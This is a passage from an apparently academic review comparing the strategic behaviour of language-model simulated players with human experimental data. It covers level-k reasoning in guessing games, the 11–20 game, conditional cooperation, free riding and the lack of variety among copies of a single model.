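### How far apart two groups of people are

Any of these scores needs a baseline, because even two samples of people differ by chance. Analysts usually split the human participants at random into two halves, measure the distance between the halves, and repeat this many times. They then measure the distance between one half and a simulated sample of the same size, since smaller samples are further apart on average. All of a person's choices must stay in the same half, or the halves will look more alike than two separate groups of people would.

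If 100 people came from the invented group above, the two halves would have an average total variation distance of about 0.09. With 1,000 people, it would be about 0.03. An experiment with 100 participants therefore couldn't show that A, at 0.05, differs from people. Always-defect would be missing from about 8% of the 50-person halves, which would make the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two groups of real people infinite. Simulated samples can also miss a behavior by chance. If a model had a 5% chance of defecting in each session, it would show no defection in 30 sessions, the number that Mei and colleagues ran for each role, about 21% of the time.

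*Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) made this kind of comparison using a survey experiment on affordable housing, with respondents grouped by political party and by whether they owned or rented. Across 18 comparisons, the average total variation distance between a Qwen model and people was 0.561, compared with 0.098 between two matched human samples. The corresponding Wasserstein distances were 0.721 and 0.147. The distance between the model and people was larger than the distance between the human samples in all 18 comparisons, so sampling variation can't explain the gap.

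An upper reference point is also useful. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025) compares its models with a uniform guess, which treats every response as equally likely. On the paper's scale, the uniform guess has a Wasserstein distance of about 0.2 from the human data, and the best score that sampling variability allows is about 0.1. A model at 0.15 would have closed only half the gap between the uniform guess and the best achievable score, though it might look accurate to someone who knew only that zero was a perfect match.

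### Rare types or correct frequencies

Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Generators*, argue that builders should cover the full range of behavior before matching how often each behavior occurs. In their view, rare users with extreme behavior cause many of the critical failures in AI products, yet a measure that weights users by their share of the population barely changes when these users are missing. They also point out that builders can resample a population with full coverage to match any target frequencies.

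The three-type example shows this. To make B match the human shares, the builder gives each always-cooperate player a weight of 0.60/0.34 = 1.76, each tit-for-tat player 1.06 and each defector 0.15. The unequal weights reduce precision, so 1,000 weighted players give about as precise an estimate as 700 unweighted ones. Weights can't add defectors to A, which has none. Reweighting also requires knowing the human shares and each simulated player's type, and it can't correct a simulated defector who doesn't behave like a human one.

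Without the correction, the choice between A and B depends on what the agent will do. In the stag hunt from earlier, mutual cooperation yields 4 a round and the safe action, which defectors choose, yields 3. In a single round, an agent trained on A learns to cooperate and earns an average of 3.8 with people. Only 67% of the players in B cooperate in the opening round, below the 75% needed to justify the risk, so an agent trained on B plays safe and earns 3. A is the better choice for this agent because its correct frequencies matter more than the type it lacks.

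Over ten rounds the ranking reverses. Nobody in A defects on a cooperative partner, so an agent that trains there has no reason to watch what its partner does. If it learns to cooperate every time, it earns 38 on average with people and nothing with a defector. Of the plans considered earlier, the best against B is to cooperate in the first round and then copy the partner's previous move, which earns an average of 39.35 with people and 27 with a defector. The averages differ little because defectors are rare, but a developer could not learn the agent's worst possible result from A.

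Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* that the variety a simulation needs depends on the question. Simulated people who vary less than real people may be good enough for studying a central tendency, or whether a collective pattern can arise at all. Their example is Thomas Schelling's model of housing, in which segregated neighborhoods form even when everyone follows the same simple rule. They ask researchers to report variance alongside the mean, and to claim only qualitative collective patterns when the variance is too low. Most of the 21 studies they reviewed compared the simulation with real data, but fewer than half explicitly assessed how much behavior varied.

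A narrow population can still produce the wrong aggregate result. The sociologist Mark Granovetter studied groups in which each person joins in once enough others have. Suppose that in a group of 100 people, one joins unprompted, one joins after seeing one other person join, one after seeing two, and so on up to 99. Everybody ends up joining. If the person who needs to see one other is replaced by someone who needs to see two, only one person joins, even though the total variation distance between the two groups is just 0.01. A builder who plans to rely on an aggregate can test for this sensitivity by adding a few members of a plausible missing type and rerunning the simulation.

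## Depth of reasoning in people and in simulated players

Economists often use a guessing game to measure how many steps people reason about one another's thinking. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. If the others picked at random, their average would be about 50 and the best guess about 33. A player who expects everyone else to guess 33 should guess about 22, and one who expects everyone else to guess 22 should guess about 15. Repeating the argument without limit leads to zero, the game's only Nash equilibrium.

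### Two models of limited reasoning

In a level-k model, level 0 plays naively and each higher level best-responds to the level below. If level-0 guesses average 50, level *k* guesses 50 × (2/3)ᵏ. A level-2 player therefore acts as if everyone else were at level 1. Camerer, Ho and Chong, in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, replace this assumption. Their players best-respond to a mixture of all the lower levels, and the shares of the levels follow a Poisson distribution, which depends only on the average number of steps, τ:

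share of level *k* = e^(−τ) × τᵏ / *k*!

With τ at 1.5, level 0 makes up 22% of players and level 1 makes up 33%. A level-2 player considers only these two groups, which are in a ratio of 40 to 60. The player expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and guesses two thirds of that, 26.7.

| Level | Share when τ = 1.5 | Guess in the level-k model | Guess in the cognitive hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
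| 0 | 22% | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 or higher | 7% | 9.9 or less | 22.8 or less |

In the level-k model, guesses keep falling toward zero as the level of reasoning rises, but in the cognitive hierarchy model they flatten out at about 22, because even the deepest thinkers allow for the many people who stop after one or two steps. A person who guesses 22 is therefore classified as level 2 under level-k but as one of the deepest thinkers under the cognitive hierarchy.

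### How many steps people take

*Unraveling in Guessing Games* (Nagel, 1995) reports the classic experiment. Groups of 15 to 18 students played for a prize of 20 German marks, about $13. In four of the ten groups, the guess closest to two thirds of the average won. First-round guesses in those four groups averaged 36.7. Nobody chose zero, and only 6% chose a number below 10. Nagel counted guesses of 30 to 37 as one step of reasoning and guesses of 20 to 25 as two, and almost half of all guesses fell into one of these ranges. No more than about 10% reflected three or more steps. 16% of guesses were 66 or higher, although two thirds of the average can never exceed 67.

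A single guess is weak evidence about how a person reasons, since someone might pick 33 for reasons unrelated to level 1. Stahl and Wilson therefore looked at each player's choices across several games. According to Nagel, their 1994 study found that players reasoned one or two steps or used an equilibrium strategy. Costa-Gomes and Crawford used 16 different guessing games in *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games* (2006), so a person who matched a level's prediction by luck in one game would probably miss it in others. They also recorded which information people looked up before choosing. Camerer and colleagues found that an average of 1.5 steps fits the data from many games. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* (Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri, 2012) reviews this research and concludes that models based on steps of reasoning often predict people's first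 responses to a game better than equilibrium does.

*The 11–20 Money Request Game* (Arad and Rubinstein, 2012) uses a game in which each step of reasoning is easy. Two players each request a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive what they request. A player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20. The natural starting point is 20, the largest guaranteed amount, so a level-1 player requests 19, a level-2 player 18 and a level-3 player 17. The players were economics students in Tel Aviv who had not studied game theory. In equilibrium, half of all requests would be for 15 or 16, but only 7% of the students requested either amount.

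Arad and Rubinstein also tested two variants. In one, a player who requests 20 gets the bonus if the other player requests 11, which makes 20 more attractive. In the other, requesting any number below 20 costs three shekels, so going down further costs nothing extra.

| Choice | Level | Basic game (108 people) | Bonus possible at 20 (72 people) | Equal cost below 20 (53 people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
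| 20 | 0 | 6% | 13% | 15% |
| 19 | 1 | 12% | 47% | 40% |
| 18 | 2 | 30% | 22% | 21% |
| 17 | 3 | 32% | 10% | 9% |
| 11 to 16 | 4 or higher, or a guess | 20% | 7% | 16% |

For the basic game, Arad and Rubinstein fitted a mixture model with an error rate of 32% and estimated shares of 5%, 13%, 39% and 43% for levels 0 to 3. These shares exclude random choices, so level-3 reasoning accounts for about 29% of all choices. The random choices could come from about a third of the students always guessing, or from all of them guessing about a third of the time. The students' written explanations support the low levels. Nobody who chose a number from 11 to 15 described five or more steps, and many called their choice a guess.

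### Why the human estimates disagree

Arad and Rubinstein fitted the cognitive hierarchy model to their basic game and found an average of 2.36 steps of reasoning, well above the 1.5 reported by Camerer and colleagues. One likely reason is that each step in the basic game takes little calculation. Arad and Rubinstein expect people to reason less deeply in more complicated games.

Arad and Rubinstein randomly assigned students from the same classes to the basic game or the first variant, so differences in ability can't explain the gap between the two. The share choosing the level-1 number rose from 12% in the basic game to 47% in the variant, and the total variation distance between the two groups' choices is more than 0.4. Arad and Rubinstein suggest that players of the variant expected more people to choose 20 and responded to that. A player's estimated level thus depends on what they expect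 of others as well as on how far they can reason.

Expectations about opponents matter in the guessing game too. In *Strategizing with AI* (2025), Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with groups of 18, in which first-year students guessed 29 on average and people at game theory conferences guessed 19. The conference audience was better trained and also had reason to expect better-trained opponents. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), people chose lower numbers against language models than against other people. Records of people playing one another may therefore be the wrong benchmark for an AI agent whose partners know it is an AI.

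Less thinking also does not always show up as a lower level. Lindner and Sutter found in *Level-k reasoning and time pressure in the 11-20 money request game* that time pressure moved people's requests closer to equilibrium, though perhaps by coincidence. Equilibrium requests are mostly low, and a level-k analysis would count low requests as deep reasoning.

### Language models in the guessing game

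Alekseenko and colleagues gave the instructions of classic guessing experiments to five language models from 2024 and 2025. They collected 50 replies from each model per experiment at a temperature of 1. The prompt described the opponents and told the model that it had the same skills and education as they did. In the version based on Nagel's two-thirds game, every model guessed well below the human average of 36.7.

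| Model | Average guess | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 22.2 | 3.4 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.2 | 2.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.9 | 4.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.8 | 7.2 |

None of the five models' 250 replies can have been 66 or more, because a single reply that high would have made that model's standard deviation larger than the reported figure. Among Nagel's students, 16% of guesses were 66 or more, so even pooling all five models would not reproduce this group. Its absence matters to the other players because high guesses raise the winning number, which is two thirds of the average. In Nagel's groups that number was about 24.5, and it would have been less than 21 without the guesses of 66 and above.

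A low guess can still be good play. The target in Nagel's experiment was 24.5, so GPT-4o's typical guess of 22 would have beaten most of the students. *BehaviorBench* (2026) treats choosing well against people and imitating a particular person as separate tasks, and uses records of human guessing games for the first. A model can do well at one and badly at the other. An agent trained with a large group of simulated people who guessed like Claude Sonnet 4 would learn to guess about 11, which is much too low for a group like Nagel's.

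A model's apparent reasoning level also depends on how the instructions are worded. When Alekseenko and colleagues paraphrased the instructions without changing the rules, GPT-4o mini's average rose from 22.2 to 33.5, close to the human figure, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 14.9 to 7.5. A builder who tried only one wording could reach opposite conclusions about how human-like either model was, depending on which one they chose.

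### Shallow reasoning in the 11–20 game

In the 11–20 game, by contrast, most language models chose as if they reasoned less deeply than people. Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024), in *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, ran 1,000 separate sessions with each of eight models between February and April 2024. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and most of the others usually requested 19 or 20, the level-1 and level-0 choices, whereas people mostly requested 17 or 18. GPT-3.5 used the whole range and varied more than people do. All eight distributions differed significantly from the human one. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus also made the same choices in both of Arad and Rubinstein's variants, although people's choices had shifted in the first.

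The models' explanations suggest that some of these choices had little to do with depth of reasoning. Some of Claude 3 Opus's explanations justified a high request as fairer to the other player, and some from both Claude models got the rule wrong, saying that the bonus goes to whoever asks for one shekel more. A level-k analysis would classify such replies as shallow reasoning.

An agent trained on such partners would earn less than it could against real people. If half of the simulated players request 20 and half request 19, the agent does best by requesting 19, which earns it an average of 19 + 0.5 × 20 = 29 shekels. Against the Tel Aviv students, only 6% of whom requested 20, the same request would earn an average of 20.2 shekels, while requesting 17 would earn 23.

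Gao and colleagues then tried to make the models answer more like people. Step-by-step prompts mostly failed, and models given sample answers tended to copy them. Only a fine-tuned GPT-4o produced a distribution statistically indistinguishable from the human one, but it had trained on the choices and reasons reported in Arad and Rubinstein's experiment, so the match shows that it could reproduce data it had seen. Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 that other researchers had fine-tuned on a large collection of human experiments, gave varied answers but still didn't match the human distribution.

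### What a model's settings can change

In the June 2026 draft on Qwen 2.5 models, Teo tested whether a builder could reproduce human variety by adjusting a model's settings. The experiment covered all 360 combinations of six model sizes, five temperatures, two levels of quantisation (storing a model's numbers less precisely to save memory), two kinds of tuning and three framings of the game. For each combination, 24 groups of four simulated players completed ten rounds of the public goods game.

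Instruction tuning had the largest effect on first-round contributions, with tuned models giving more than base models, which only continue text. Larger models and higher temperatures produced more spread in the first round, while quantisation and framing had no significant overall effect. Together, the settings explained only 15% of the variation in spread among the 360 combinations. Teo concludes that settings can reproduce some of the spread in human behavior but not the mixture of types that produces it.

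People's contributions also fell over time, by an average of 0.91 tokens a round, while the models' rose by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens at every model size. Teo takes this as evidence that the models did not revise their expectations as the game went on. The lack of variety within each group could also be a cause. Each group consisted of four copies of one model with the same settings, so a conditional cooperator would rarely have met a free rider whose low contributions gave it a reason to give less.

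Two further tests fit Teo's reading better. The instruction-tuned 32-billion-parameter model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end than when it lasted ten rounds, so the description of the game affected its choices. But when the prompt announced the final round, the model kept giving its usual amount at all but one temperature, whereas people typically give less. Teo infers that the model retrieves a response to a familiar kind of game rather than working out what the current round calls for, but acknowledges that choices alone can't establish what happens inside a model.

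Simulated players also differed from people in a version of the game where players could pay one token to take three from someone else. In the human data, this option raised final-round contributions from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens, but in the simulated groups contributions fell slightly at every model size. With the models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, simulated players tended to punish those who had contributed more.

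Teo also had the models play the guessing game, with 30 simulated players per configuration, and each model's guesses clustered at one or two numbers. The results show why it is risky to infer a level of reasoning from a single number. The 3-billion-parameter model guessed about 0.9 in its most compressed version, which looks like near-equilibrium play, but about 44.5 with less compression. Compression (quantisation) therefore had a large effect here, though it had no average effect in the public goods game. The largest model always answered 44.44, which is less than one step down from 50 but exactly two steps down from 100, the starting point for a player who reasons by ruling out numbers that can't win.

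### Do more capable models move toward equilibrium?

Teo (2026, *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*) argues that language models retrieve the textbook solutions of well-known games, while people depart from those solutions because their ability to calculate is limited. If so, more capable models would be less accurate substitutes for people. Alekseenko and colleagues provide some support for this with tests of older Llama models in Nagel's two-thirds game. The average guess was 53 for the model with 1 billion parameters, 39 with 3 billion, 43 with 8 billion, 34 with 70 billion and 18 with 405 billion. Two of these averages are close to the human average of 36.7, but random answers can produce an average near 50, so the smaller models may not have been reasoning as people do.

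Teo's Qwen experiment adds little to this. Guesses fell steadily with model size at three of the five temperatures, but only after Teo excluded two of the six sizes, including the largest. The remaining four models would fall into that order by chance one time in 24.

Models can guess lower without solving the game. With two players, the lower number always wins, so a player who guesses zero can never lose. Yet when the opponent was a first-year student, the five main models that Alekseenko and colleagues tested all guessed between 18 and 26 on average.

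Other games show no general movement toward equilibrium. In the 11–20 game, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus mostly chose numbers that together account for only 15% of equilibrium play. For *Not Yet* (2026), Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues held tournaments in late 2025 in which each entrant divided 100 campaign trips among nine states and won a state by sending more trips than the opponent. People took all top ten places, even when popular language models supplied as many strategies as people did. The models' strategies were also simpler and more stereotyped. *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* (2025) found that language-model agents reasoned at levels 0 to 1 in the guessing game, below the levels reported for people.

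Familiarity with a game may explain part of this pattern. Gao and colleagues asked their models to write out the instructions of both games. The models succeeded 75% to 100% of the time for the guessing game and almost never for the 11–20 game, so the low guesses may partly reflect the models' training data. But familiarity doesn't always lead to equilibrium play. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* itself lists an experiment in which GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time in a single-round prisoner's dilemma, compared with 37% for people, although the game is famous and its equilibrium is never to cooperate.

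The claim therefore holds for some models in the guessing game but not in general. Stronger models have since replaced all those tested here, and better reasoning need not lead them to guess zero. Against Nagel's students, for example, a player who predicted the group perfectly would guess about 24. A population of such players would still match people poorly, because they would all give the same answer.

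### Telling a model to reason less

If a model reasons too deeply, describing it as a less reflective person might help. Alekseenko and colleagues tried something similar by telling models that they and their opponents had scored low on a test of cognitive reflection, which measures whether people check their first intuition. In the two-thirds game, the average guesses were 23 to 30, compared with 0.4 to 19 when the models were told that everyone had scored high. The low-score averages were closer to that of Nagel's students, but the standard deviations were only 4.6 to 6.1, and once again none of the replies can have been 66 or higher. The instruction shifted the guesses but left them nearly as uniform as before.

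In the 11–20 game, Gao and colleagues gave models personas based on the age, sex, education and other details of 143 Americans, but the models' answers became no more varied. Telling GPT-3.5 to play as a human or as a rational player made its answers less varied and shifted them toward levels of reasoning that people seldom use.

Simulating a mixture of reasoning depths requires giving different players different instructions. Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, instructed copies of GPT-4o to reason at different depths, and a mixture of the copies, weighted using the human data, closely matched the human choices in the 11–20 game. If a researcher had taken the weights from the basic game and kept each copy at its assigned level, the simulated population would have had far too few level-1 players for the variant in which 20 can also win the bonus.

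## Cooperation and fairness types in people and in simulated players

A player's depth of reasoning does not determine how much they will give. In the public goods game, a player earns the most by keeping every token, whatever the others do, and seeing this takes only one step of reasoning. Most people still give something, and the amount usually depends on what others give. A simulated population can therefore match people's depth of reasoning and still fail to reproduce how much they give.

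### Reading a contribution table

Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, had 44 Zurich students play the game once, in groups of four. Each student chose an ordinary contribution from 0 to 20 tokens and then filled in a contribution table of the kind described earlier. A die roll picked one member of each group, who then gave the amount their table listed for the average of the others' ordinary contributions. Any entry could therefore cost the student real money, and because nobody played again, students had nothing to gain from a reputation for generosity.

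Students counted as free riders only if all 21 entries were zero. They counted as conditional cooperators if their entries rose without a dip, or with a few dips around a clear upward trend (a positive rank correlation, significant at the 1% level). A third group had "hump-shaped" tables, in which the entries rose until the others gave about 10 tokens and then fell.

| Type | Students | Share | Average ordinary contribution |
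|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator | 22 | 50% | 8.4 |
| Free rider | 13 | 30% | 2.0 |
| Hump-shaped | 6 | 14% | 9.0 |
| Other | 3 | 7% | 12.7 |

The free riders contributed 2.0 tokens on average, which looks odd given that their table was full of zeros. The standard deviation was 5.3, so most of those tokens must have come from one or two people, who were perhaps confused or undecided.

Only four of the conditional cooperators matched the others' contributions exactly. Most gave somewhat less, and Fischbacher and colleagues suggest that this shortfall, together with the free riders, explains why contributions fall when groups play repeatedly. Suppose three players each give what the rest of the group averaged in the previous round, and the fourth gives nothing. If the three start at 10 tokens, they give 6.7 in the second round, 4.4 in the third and less than one by the seventh. If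 the fourth player also started at 10 and followed the same rule, all four would keep giving 10. If 30% of people are free riders, about three quarters of randomly formed groups of four contain at least one, so a simulation without free riders gets the behavior of most groups wrong, including that of their cooperators.

### How firm the human shares are

The 30% share of free riders comes from 13 people out of 44 and has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so it is too imprecise to be an exact target for builders. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, collected 17 replications with more than 7,000 individual observations. They found that researchers had applied the classification criteria inconsistently, so they tightened the definitions and reclassified the data. Conditional cooperation was still the most common pattern and free riding was frequent, while people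 who give a fixed amount above zero were very rare. *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022) reports that review's average share of conditional cooperators as 62%. Of its own 845 participants in Lausanne, 76% were conditional cooperators and 10% were free riders. Shares also vary between societies. *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025) puts free riders at 8.5% in 134 Honduran villages, though it inferred types from repeated play.

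Some of the variation comes from how people are classified. *New Categories of Conditional Contribution Strategies in the Public Goods Game* (2025) applied the original rules to 265 answers to a Hungarian online questionnaire, with no money at stake, and counted 80% conditional cooperators and 7% free riders. The share of free riders rises to 24% if the term also covers two other groups: people who never give as much as a quarter of their endowment, and people who never give more than the others do and sometimes give less. Someone who always gives half of what others give is a conditional cooperator under the first scheme and a free rider under the second. The difference would matter to an agent trying to keep a group's contributions up, because such a person lowers the average.

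The tables may not measure a preference at all. The Lausanne participants filled in the table twice, once for a group of people and once for a group of computer players that contributed at random and kept no earnings. Contributing to a computer benefits nobody and costs the giver money, yet average contributions to the computers were 89% as large as those to people, and 69% of participants were conditional cooperators toward the computers. Someone who cares about fairness and understands the game should cooperate conditionally with people and give the computers nothing, but only 7% did this.

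*The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* favors confusion as at least part of the explanation, since many people wrongly believe they earn the most by matching what others give. It also acknowledges that a habit of cooperating might carry over to machines. The Hungarian answers fit confusion less well. Among the 138 respondents who got both comprehension questions right, exact matching was more common than in the whole sample (55% against 43%) and consistently low giving was rarer (6% against 11%). But those questions tested whether people could calculate a payoff, and a person can do that without noticing that giving nothing always earns the most.

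Confused cooperators are still part of the population that a builder's agent will meet, but why they cooperate matters when circumstances change. People who match others because they misread the payoffs could become free riders after a clearer explanation or a few rounds of experience. A simulation that gives them a lasting taste for fairness would miss that change.

### Weights on other people's payoffs

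Economists who take the preferences seriously describe them with social preference models, in which a player cares about someone else's payoff as well as their own. In a common version, the player picks whichever option has the highest

*U* = (1 − *w*) × own payoff + *w* × other's payoff

The weight *w* equals β when the player is ahead of the other person and α when behind. For a selfish player, both are zero. A player with a negative α will give up some of their own payoff to avoid falling behind. For example, a player with an α of −0.2 might choose between 10 for each person, and 11 for themselves and 20 for the other. They value the second option at 1.2 × 11 − 0.2 × 20 = 9.2 and the equal split at 10, so they take the equal split.

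Two weights are enough to produce several of the types in the contribution tables. Assume that the player compares themselves with the average of the other three. Giving a token costs the player 0.6 and raises that average by 0.4, so *U* changes by

−0.6 × (1 − *w*) + 0.4 × *w* = *w* − 0.6

A player who has given less than the others is ahead of them, so β applies. If β is below 0.6, the player gives nothing. If β is above 0.6 and α is below 0.6, the player gives exactly as much as the others, which is conditional cooperation. If both weights are above 0.6, the player gives everything.

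The cutoff depends on the game. If each token in the pot returned 0.5 to every player instead of 0.4, the cutoff would fall to 0.5, and a person with a β of 0.55 would change from a free rider into a conditional cooperator with the same preferences. Baader, Gächter and colleagues found that people did cooperate conditionally more often when defecting would have gained them less or cost the other player more. In a second study, they had people play 64 social dilemmas and estimated each person's decision noise and social preferences together. Most people put a significantly positive weight on others' payoffs. Baader and colleagues conclude that conditional cooperation depends on preferences and incentives and is not a fixed trait. A simulated person given a label such as "free rider" will behave the same way in every version of the game, but one given a pair of weights can change as people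 do.

Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2019), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, fitted a finite mixture model to the choices of Swiss students. The model used weights of this kind, plus terms for repaying kind and unkind acts. They found three types. About 40% of the students were strongly altruistic and put a substantial weight on the other person's payoff, even when they had less. About half were moderately altruistic, with small positive weights. The remaining tenth or so were averse to being behind and would give up money to reduce the payoff of someone who had more, but were otherwise close to selfish.

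No purely selfish type emerged, although 30% of the people in Zurich were free riders. The cutoff explains most of this apparent conflict, because a person who puts a small positive weight on others' payoffs still gives nothing when giving is expensive. A builder who treated every free rider as purely selfish would create simulated partners who never give, even when giving costs them little.

The types also depend on which games people play. For *Humans Display a Reduced Set of Consistent Behavioral Phenotypes in Dyadic Games*, Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues (2016) had 541 volunteers play many two-person games, including prisoner's dilemmas and stag hunts with varying payoffs, and let a clustering algorithm group the players without naming any types in advance. It found five groups:

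- Envious players (30%) avoided ending up with less than their partner.
- Pessimists (21%) chose the option with the better worst case.
- Optimists (20%) went for the highest payoff on offer, as if the partner would help them reach it.
- Trustful players (17%) cooperated in almost every game.
- The last group (12%) showed no clear pattern and may have chosen at random.

Optimists and pessimists differ in what they expect of a partner. A contribution table deliberately removes the effect of those expectations by showing players what the others give. Neither list of types therefore gives the distribution of human types in general, and a builder needs the list drawn from games like those the agent will face.

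### A simulated population with one type

In the 2026 experiment by Downes and colleagues, described earlier, each group consisted of four agents running on the same model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick or Amazon Nova Pro. In each of eight periods, an agent could take up to 36 units from the shared stock. Afterwards it filled in a withdrawal schedule, the counterpart of a contribution table.

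The researchers varied what an agent had to lose. In one condition, the prompt described the payoffs but nothing depended on them. In another, each agent started with a reserve of 50 units, paid 20 per period in operating costs and dropped out permanently if its reserve ran out, so it had to take an average of at least 13.75 units per period to last eight periods. A third condition left out the description of what happened to the materials.

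The earlier finding that 92% to 100% of each model's agents fell into a single cooperative type comes from the condition without stakes. Stakes changed how much some agents said they would take. When others took little, Llama agents with a reserve asked for about 18 units, just enough to live on, while those without one asked for 30 or more. Nova agents also asked for less, but Claude agents did not change. Nova agents became more varied as well, and the share in the main type fell to 51%. No agent in any condition said it would take the maximum regardless of what others took, which was the definition of a free rider here. If the true rate of free riders were 5%, a group of 60 agents, the size used here, would include at least one about 95% of the time.

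The design flaw mentioned earlier made free riding harmless and often useful in this game, because the software granted every request in full and the stock always recovered. Between 22% and 32% of the agents with a reserve went bankrupt by taking too little. Downes and colleagues read this as evidence that the models followed a familiar script about shared resources rather than responding to the payoffs. That may be right, but the Lausanne participants did something similar when 83% of them paid to cooperate with computers. The two groups differ in that the other 17% of the participants worked out that giving was pointless and kept everything.

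The experiment's most serious limit is that it posed no real dilemma. It also gave the agents no personas and compared them with people who had played a different game, that of Fischbacher and colleagues. It used only one temperature and one ordering of the prompt. The condition with stakes added a running balance, arithmetic and regular feedback as well as the threat of removal, so any of these could have caused the change in behavior. Another 47 agents went bankrupt before they could fill in a schedule, although they had taken the least and were unlikely to be hidden free riders.

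The main type may be further from human behavior than its name suggests. Downes and colleagues treat taking less when others take more as the counterpart of conditional cooperation. But leaving a unit in the stock is like contributing one, so these agents give more when others give less, whereas the Zurich conditional cooperators gave less. *New Categories of Conditional Contribution Strategies in the Public Goods Game* found nobody among its 265 respondents who gave more when others gave less, and cites two experiments that found 2 such people among 72 and 6 among 36. Downes and colleagues report a total variation distance of 0.44 between Claude's agents without stakes and the human types. If only agents that match others count as conditional cooperators, the distance is about 0.92, and for Llama it is 1, the maximum. Restraint makes sense when others are about to exhaust a shared stock,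 so these distances don't deserve much weight until people have played the same game.

The agents' play doesn't fully match their schedules either. In the last period, Claude's agents without stakes took 17.7 units more than their mid-game average, and Llama's took 9.2 more. An agent trained with them could learn to expect partners with cooperative schedules to take more at the end.

### Models that free-ride

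Some language models do free-ride. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran public goods games between January and March 2025, each with seven copies of a single model. In each of 15 rounds, every agent received 20 tokens and joined one of two groups, each with its own pot. Members of one group could then spend a token to give another member one token or take three away. The other group had no rewards or punishments.

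| Model | Average contribution | Choices of 15 tokens or more | Choices of 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 92% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 83% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 77% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 53% | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 66% | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 11% | 0% |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 0% | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 44% | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 24% | 69% |

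The first four are conventional models, and they always gave more than 5 tokens. The rest are OpenAI models trained to reason at length before answering. In its explanations, o1-mini often wrote that giving nothing would maximize its own payoff.

The percentages for o1-preview and o3-mini at its high setting count choices, not players, so their many high and many low contributions don't establish that these models reproduce the mix of player types in human groups. Each model played only one game, so its figures rest on 105 choices by seven copies. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe both models as swinging between cooperation and defection, as seven changeable players would, rather than as a stable majority of cooperators with a minority of free riders. The records of individual copies could settle whether the players were changeable or had lasting types. If every copy independently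 gave little in half of its rounds, the copies' rates of low giving would have a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points, and lasting types would spread those rates much further.

The 30% figure is also the wrong human share for this game. The game adapts an experiment by Gürerk and colleagues in which people contributed 18.3 tokens on average, and free riding had almost disappeared by the end because people moved into the group with sanctions. Llama 3.3 70B's average contribution is close to that, but it got there differently. People punished 1.66 times for every reward, while every model rewarded more often than it punished. An agent that learned from such partners would rarely have been punished for contributing little, though people would probably punish it for that.

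No single model in either experiment produced both cooperators and free riders in human proportions. The conventional models of early 2025 and the three tested in 2026 produced only cooperators, while o1-mini produced mostly free riding. But not all newer reasoning models defect. GPT-5.2 played mostly tit-for-tat in Anwar and Georgalos's repeated prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating can raise a player's payoff. Downes and colleagues expect reasoning to push models toward whatever the stated payoffs reward, which fits both o1-mini's free riding and GPT-5.2's tit-for-tat. If they are right, a stronger reasoner will cooperate in one game and act selfishly in another, but its copies will still behave like one another in each game.

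### Why copies of a model agree

Researchers have offered several explanations for the sameness. The simplest is that one model plays every part. Developers also train assistants to be helpful, and that helpfulness may carry over into the game. The cooperation could instead come from pretraining, since much human writing approves of it. Downes and colleagues argue that the deeper cause is that a model learns to predict text, and nothing in that text ever benefits or harms it.

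The evidence is mixed on whether assistant training makes models more cooperative. Downes and colleagues cite work by Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), who traced a cooperative tendency inside Llama 3 8B and found it stronger before instruction tuning than after. By contrast, Teo's tuned Qwen 2.5 models contributed more than the base versions. Each result covers one family of small, old models, so the balance between the two causes may differ from model to model.

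A lack of stakes cannot explain the absence of free riders in simulated populations, because o1-mini had nothing at stake and free-rode in most of its choices. Downes and colleagues can reply that o1-mini was only following the stated payoffs. But then stated payoffs are enough to produce a free rider, and this doesn't explain why a simulated population lacks a mix of players who free-ride and players who don't.

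Assistant training, pretraining and missing stakes could each explain why a model is more cooperative than people, but none of them gives a reason for 60 copies with the same prompt to differ in any lasting way. Nor is there any other reason to expect lasting differences, since the copies had nothing to tell them apart, unlike people, who come to an experiment with different temperaments and histories. Downes and colleagues object that the shared behavior is always cooperative, whereas a narrowing of the output could settle on any behavior. The o1-mini results weaken that objection because those copies mostly settled on defection.

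Using one model in every role is therefore the most likely reason the copies behave alike, while the other three factors help determine which behavior they share. The single-model explanation is also the least tested in this setting, as Downes and colleagues acknowledge. The personas that Gao and colleagues tried in the 11–20 game added no variety, so a few demographic details may not be enough to make copies differ.

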